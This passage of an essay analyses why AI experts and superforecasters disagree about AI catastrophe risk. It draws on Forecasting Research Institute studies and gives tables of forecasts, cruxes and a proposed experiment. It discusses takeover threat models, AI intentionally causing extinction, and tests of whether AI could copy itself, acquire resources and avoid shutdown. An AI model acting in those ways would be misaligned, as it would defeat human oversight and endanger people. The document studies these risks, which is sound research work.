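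Someone independent then has to check the work. Participants thought it might be reasonable to require AI companies to produce the first risk models of their own systems, since they know the most about them, but that outsiders should be able to challenge the results. An organisation that a company pays for other services shouldn't also audit that company. Several participants liked the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which compares models from many independent teams, but they noted that governments with an interest in low estimates can put pressure on a body that works by consensus.

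## Does the choice of model explain why AI experts and superforecasters disagree?

AI experts usually give much higher probabilities of AI catastrophe than superforecasters do. The two groups might be using different models. If superforecasters estimated only the chance of a takeover, while experts also included misuse, war and gradual disempowerment, they could agree on the probability of each step toward a takeover and still report very different totals. They might also disagree about whether catastrophe or survival requires a long chain of events.

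The Forecasting Research Institute has run two studies that bear on both possibilities, although it designed neither to test them.

### The 2022 tournament

The first study was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields relevant to existential risk. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, where they could read each other's reasoning and revise their forecasts. The institute gave prizes for persuasive written arguments. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored until then, it rewarded people on the long-range questions for predicting what other forecasters would say.

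*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports median forecasts of the risk from AI by 2100. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

The superforecasters put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe at 4 percent, almost twice their figure for AI, and that of a biological catastrophe at 1.8 percent. But they rated AI the most likely cause of extinction, several times as likely as nuclear weapons. Experts gave higher figures than superforecasters for nuclear and biological extinction too, but the two groups differed most about AI.

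Debating the risk of AI catastrophe didn't bring the views of the AI experts and superforecasters together. The makeup of the two groups may be one reason. Forty-two percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a common subject, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

### What counts as caused by AI

If a terrorist uses AI to design a virus, a forecaster could call the resulting pandemic an AI catastrophe or a biological one. In the institute's second study, from 2023, a catastrophe counted as caused by AI if more than 80 percent of a panel of researchers believed it wouldn't have happened without developments in AI after 2022. An AI-designed pathogen would count if the attacker couldn't have made it without AI, and a nuclear war would count if AI had set it off. A war that would have happened anyway wouldn't count, even if both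 sides used AI to fight it.

At least one sceptic in that study understood the rule this way. Blake (an alias, like all the participants' names) said that a lethal virus made with AI would probably count, and so would a nuclear war that followed from AI shifting the balance of power. Apart from an asteroid strike, Blake found it hard to imagine a disaster on that scale this century in which AI didn't play a major part. So Blake was considering several routes, but still gave only a 1.5 percent chance that AI would kill 60 percent of humanity within five years.

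Participants in the 2022 tournament may not have applied the same rule, because they answered separate questions about AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Some may have counted an AI-designed virus only as a pathogen. But this can't explain the gap. Even if AI would cause every nuclear and biological catastrophe the superforecasters foresaw, and they left all of these out of their AI figure, adding their three figures gives at most 7.9 percent. That is well below the 12 percent that experts gave to AI alone. For extinction, the same extreme assumption would raise the superforecasters' figure from 0.38 to about half a percent, compared with the experts' 3 percent.

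### Eleven against eleven

The 2023 study was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the institute expected each of them to give more than 10 percent.

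Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on an online forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The debate caused little of even these small changes. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI more seriously.

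The concerned group's median was still about 167 times the sceptics'. The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so this ratio is a poor measure of how far apart experts and superforecasters usually are. The tournament's ratio of about eight is a better measure.

The study defined an existential catastrophe as any of the following:

- human extinction;
- a population below 1 million for at least a million years, starting before 2100;
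- a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year for at least a million years, starting before 2100.

The question didn't count disempowerment in a prosperous world, and this lowered at least one forecast. A concerned participant reduced their estimate from 65 to 55 percent after giving more weight to takeovers in which AI leaves people alive, though they hadn't become more optimistic about keeping control of AI.

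### A wider question

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The set included:

- extinction, whether people used AI to cause it, AI caused it deliberately, or it was an accident;
- a fall in the human population to less than half its 2023 level because of AI;
- a fall in human well-being below 4 out of 10, because of either misuse or AI that nobody had directed to do harm.

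For well-being, the study used the median country's score in a worldwide survey of how people rate their lives. That score was about 5.7 in 2020–2022.

On this question, the medians were 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics. This is the closest either study came to testing whether the groups would agree if they considered more ways for AI to go wrong. But the institute had changed both the outcomes and the period, so the similar medians are weaker support for that idea than they appear. Rosenberg and colleagues also report answers for the wider set of outcomes by 2100, which lets us separate the effects of the two changes.

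| Question | Concerned | Sceptics | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 points | 167 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 points | 32 |
| Any outcome in the wider set by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27 points | 4.6 |
| Any outcome in the wider set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 1.3 |

Counting more outcomes over the same period cuts the ratio between the two groups' estimates from 167 to about 5, which is most of the convergence by that measure. In percentage points, counting more outcomes widens the gap from 20 to 27, and all of the convergence comes from the longer period. Both descriptions are accurate, because the ratio shows how differently two people see a small risk, while the difference in points shows how much more probability one of them gives to a bad outcome.

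The longer period matters because the groups expect trouble at different times. The concerned group put the risk at 35 percent before 2100, 3 percent in the following century and 1 percent in the rest of the thousand years. The sceptics gave 7.6, 12 and 20 percent. These add up to nearly 40 percent, but the sceptics' median for the whole period was 30, because the medians for separate periods needn't add up to the median for the total. The 10-point difference by the end of the thousand years may therefore be partly due to how the institute summarised the answers.

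Even the wider set leaves out one of the main routes, gradual disempowerment in which people lose all influence but live comfortably, because their well-being would stay above 4 out of 10. In a separate question that comes closer to this route, the institute asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Some participants didn't think such a change would necessarily be bad, but counting it as a catastrophe would probably put the groups further apart for 2100, at least in percentage points.

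### Which routes divide them

If the sceptics had low totals because they considered only takeover, we would expect the groups to agree fairly well about takeover and to differ over everything else. The detailed answers for 2100 show the reverse. (The ratios in this table come from the unrounded medians.)

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% | 800 |
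| AI causes extinction by accident or side effect | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| People intentionally use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% | 18 |
| AI or its users more than halve the population, without extinction | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| Very low well-being, mainly from misuse | 2% | 4% | 0.5 |
| Very low well-being, mainly from AI without human direction | 1% | 2.5% | 0.4 |

The groups disagree most about extinction that an AI system intends, the outcome closest to Carlsmith's chain. They disagree much less about misuse. The sceptics were more worried than the concerned group about people using AI to make life miserable, for example by setting up a worldwide surveillance state. Very low well-being makes up 6.5 of the roughly 7.6 percentage points in the sceptics' total for the wider set of outcomes.

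The sceptics had considered other routes to catastrophe but mostly expected them to end in something less than extinction, so the disagreement is about severity. Adding routes to the model raises the sceptics' total risk estimate a great deal if surveillance states count as catastrophes, but hardly at all if only extinction counts.

### Each side sees a chain on the other side

When the institute asked participants what they disagreed about most, three sceptics' first answer was that extinction would take a long series of events, each uncertain. The sceptics were also wary of long arguments in general, because the world is complicated and theories about its future are usually wrong. This second objection is separate, because it is about how many steps of reasoning we should trust when there is little evidence to check them against, rather than how many events must happen.

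The concerned group reversed the first objection, arguing that a long list of things had to go right for humanity to survive. A participant with the alias Teshi called the sceptics' approach "default-success", because it multiplies the probabilities of everything needed for extinction, and the concerned group's approach "default-failure", because it multiplies the probabilities of everything needed for survival. Both groups agree that an outcome is unlikely if it requires many things to happen, but they disagree about whether that outcome is extinction or survival.

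This is the best evidence that the choice of model matters, because Teshi describes the same choice that separates Carlsmith's chain of premises from Soares's list of things that must go right. The groups may not have discussed it enough. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics' account of the concerned position omits the concerned group's first argument, that survival needs many things to go right. The sceptics did mention fast progress, the difficulty of alignment and careless developers, but they could understand each of those arguments without seeing that the other side thinks survival is the unlikely outcome.

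Still, the disagreement could have led to the two approaches, rather than the reverse. Someone who already expects AI to behave well will ask what would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. The groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group noted that the arrival of humans drove many less intelligent species extinct. Either comparison could make one outcome seem like the default before anyone calculates a probability.

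Another reader of the summary suggested that the concerned group needs longer arguments because it is predicting a break with the past, whereas a sceptic can say that nothing like this has ever happened. A third replied that this doesn't make long arguments more reliable. Both could be right, and we would learn more by finding out whether the concerned participants trust arguments of this kind about subjects other than AI.

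### Disagreements inside the chain

Other differences would remain even if both groups agreed on a model. Many sceptics, like RAND's team, thought it would be extremely hard to kill everyone. This explains part of the gap, because the ratio between the two groups' estimates falls from 167 to 32 when the question changes from extinction to the deaths of 60 percent of humanity. But a 32-fold gap remains, so most of the dispute isn't about whether anyone would survive.

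They also disagreed about how likely AI would be to have dangerous goals. The sceptics accepted that a system could have dangerous goals but saw no good reason to think such goals were much more likely than harmless ones. The concerned group thought that instrumental convergence would make most goals dangerous in a capable enough system.

The study looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's forecasts. The two groups had different top cruxes. The concerned group would learn a lot from whether at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates of the risk, but the median sceptic would learn nothing. Progress in lethal technologies was among the most informative questions for the sceptics, but it made no difference to the median concerned participant. The exact rankings are uncertain because each group had only 11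 people, but the pattern makes sense. Both groups are asking about steps in a takeover. The concerned group mainly wants to know whether people can control the goals of AI, and the sceptics want to know whether AI could kill everyone and whether it will try to gain power.

The question that would do most to reduce disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The study estimated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. Most of that change would come from the concerned group lowering its risk estimates if no such abilities were found.

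### Dates and track records

The groups largely agree that powerful AI is coming, which makes different timelines a less likely explanation for their disagreement. In 2023, the median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would surpass people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. In a survey the institute published in June 2026, experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same date for AGI.

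This leaves less of the gap for Carlsmith's first premise to explain, though timing still explains some of it. Many sceptics expected a long delay between AI that is good at most mental work and AI that could overpower humanity. They thought some important tasks would still need people and that robots would improve slowly. The median sceptic also gave a 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4 percent in the concerned group.

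In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI when they assumed that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070. Their new estimate was about 1 percent, still below the 3 percent that AI experts gave without that assumption.

Past accuracy doesn't show which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the tournament's forecasts with what had happened by mid-2025 and finds that the superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. The comparison covers 38 of the 172 questions, on subjects including AI benchmarks, bioweapons and renewable energy, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Forecasting these subjects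 takes different knowledge from judging whether AI will end humanity, but if one group had been far more accurate, that would have been some reason to give its views more weight.

The tournament also gave a reason for caution about the most worried participants. Their forecasts about AI were particularly extreme in the long range but not in the short range, and they overestimated how worried other people would be. This could mean that people look harder for evidence that supports their views when nobody can soon prove them wrong. It could also mean that these participants expect the danger to come later, in which case we should expect their short-range forecasts to be moderate.

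### How much the model could explain

Leaving out routes explains very little of the disagreement about existential catastrophe by 2100. Suppose the sceptics had counted only extinction that AI intends, and had forgotten misuse and accidents. Including those two routes would have raised their total from 0.02 to 0.06 percent. (Adding medians is rough, but good enough here.) The concerned group's three figures add up to 15.5 percent, more than 250 times the sceptics' 0.06 percent. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, this omission would account for about a sixth of the gap. The true share is probably smaller, because the sceptics did consider misuse and accidents.

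The choice between a chain for catastrophe and a chain for survival could explain more. The two figures in Soares's example, 5 and 77.5 percent, differ by about 15 times. An effect that large would more than cover the tournament's eightfold gap over extinction, but it would still leave the medians from 2023 about 11 times apart. This is only an example of how much the choice could matter, and neither study measured its effect.

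Some evidence suggests that the effect is smaller. One sceptic in the 2023 study gave a direct forecast of 0.2 percent, but got about a hundredth of that by answering a series of questions based on Carlsmith's premises. The participant had deliberately kept the direct forecast higher, partly because 2100 is so far away and partly out of reluctance to say zero. But even the direct forecast was a hundred times lower than the concerned group's median, so this participant would have been a sceptic without the chain. And when superforecasters and Carlsmith used the same six premises, the superforecasters' overall estimate was still 1 percent and Carlsmith's 5 percent.

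The choice of model therefore probably explains a small part of the two groups' disagreement about extinction, and possibly a moderate part if people's sense of the default outcome shapes the rest of their reasoning. It matters much more when people compare "the risk from AI" without saying which outcomes they mean, since a sceptic could honestly answer 0.12 percent or 7.6 percent for the same century, depending on the outcomes counted.

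### An experiment that would measure it

To measure the effect directly, researchers would have to separate the model from the numbers that people put into it. They could begin by interviewing some AI experts and superforecasters about how they think a catastrophe would happen, then use the interviews to build two models, one typical of each group. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues conducted similar interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, and turned them into simplified Bayesian networks and 75 forecasting questions.

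The researchers would then recruit a few hundred new people from each group, without choosing them for their views. A random half of each group would fill in the experts' model and the other half would fill in the superforecasters' model. Everyone would use the same endpoint, end date and rule for what AI causes. With invented numbers, the median totals might look like this:

| | AI experts' probabilities | Superforecasters' probabilities |
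|---|---|---|
| Experts' model | 12% | 1.5% |
| Superforecasters' model | 8% | 1% |

When each group uses its own model, the experts' estimate is 12 times the superforecasters'. Changing only the model changes the estimate by a factor of 1.5, and changing only the group changes it by a factor of eight. On a logarithmic scale, the model would explain about 16 percent of the gap. It would explain nearly all of the gap if, in both columns, the top row were much closer to 12 percent and the bottom row much closer to 1 percent.

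The experts' model might have more routes to catastrophe and also treat survival as the outcome that needs many conditions. Two more versions, each with only one of those features, would show which of them mattered. Another random group should estimate the risk directly, without a model, to check whether filling one in changes people's answers at all. This comparison would also test for the unpacking effect in estimates of AI risk, since a long list of routes might raise everyone's total.

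Every version of the experiment would also have to use the same scale and the same examples. When the tournament's researchers surveyed the general public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million after they changed how they asked. Either the examples they gave or the switch from percentages to odds could have caused the drop, and a change that large would hide any effect of the model.
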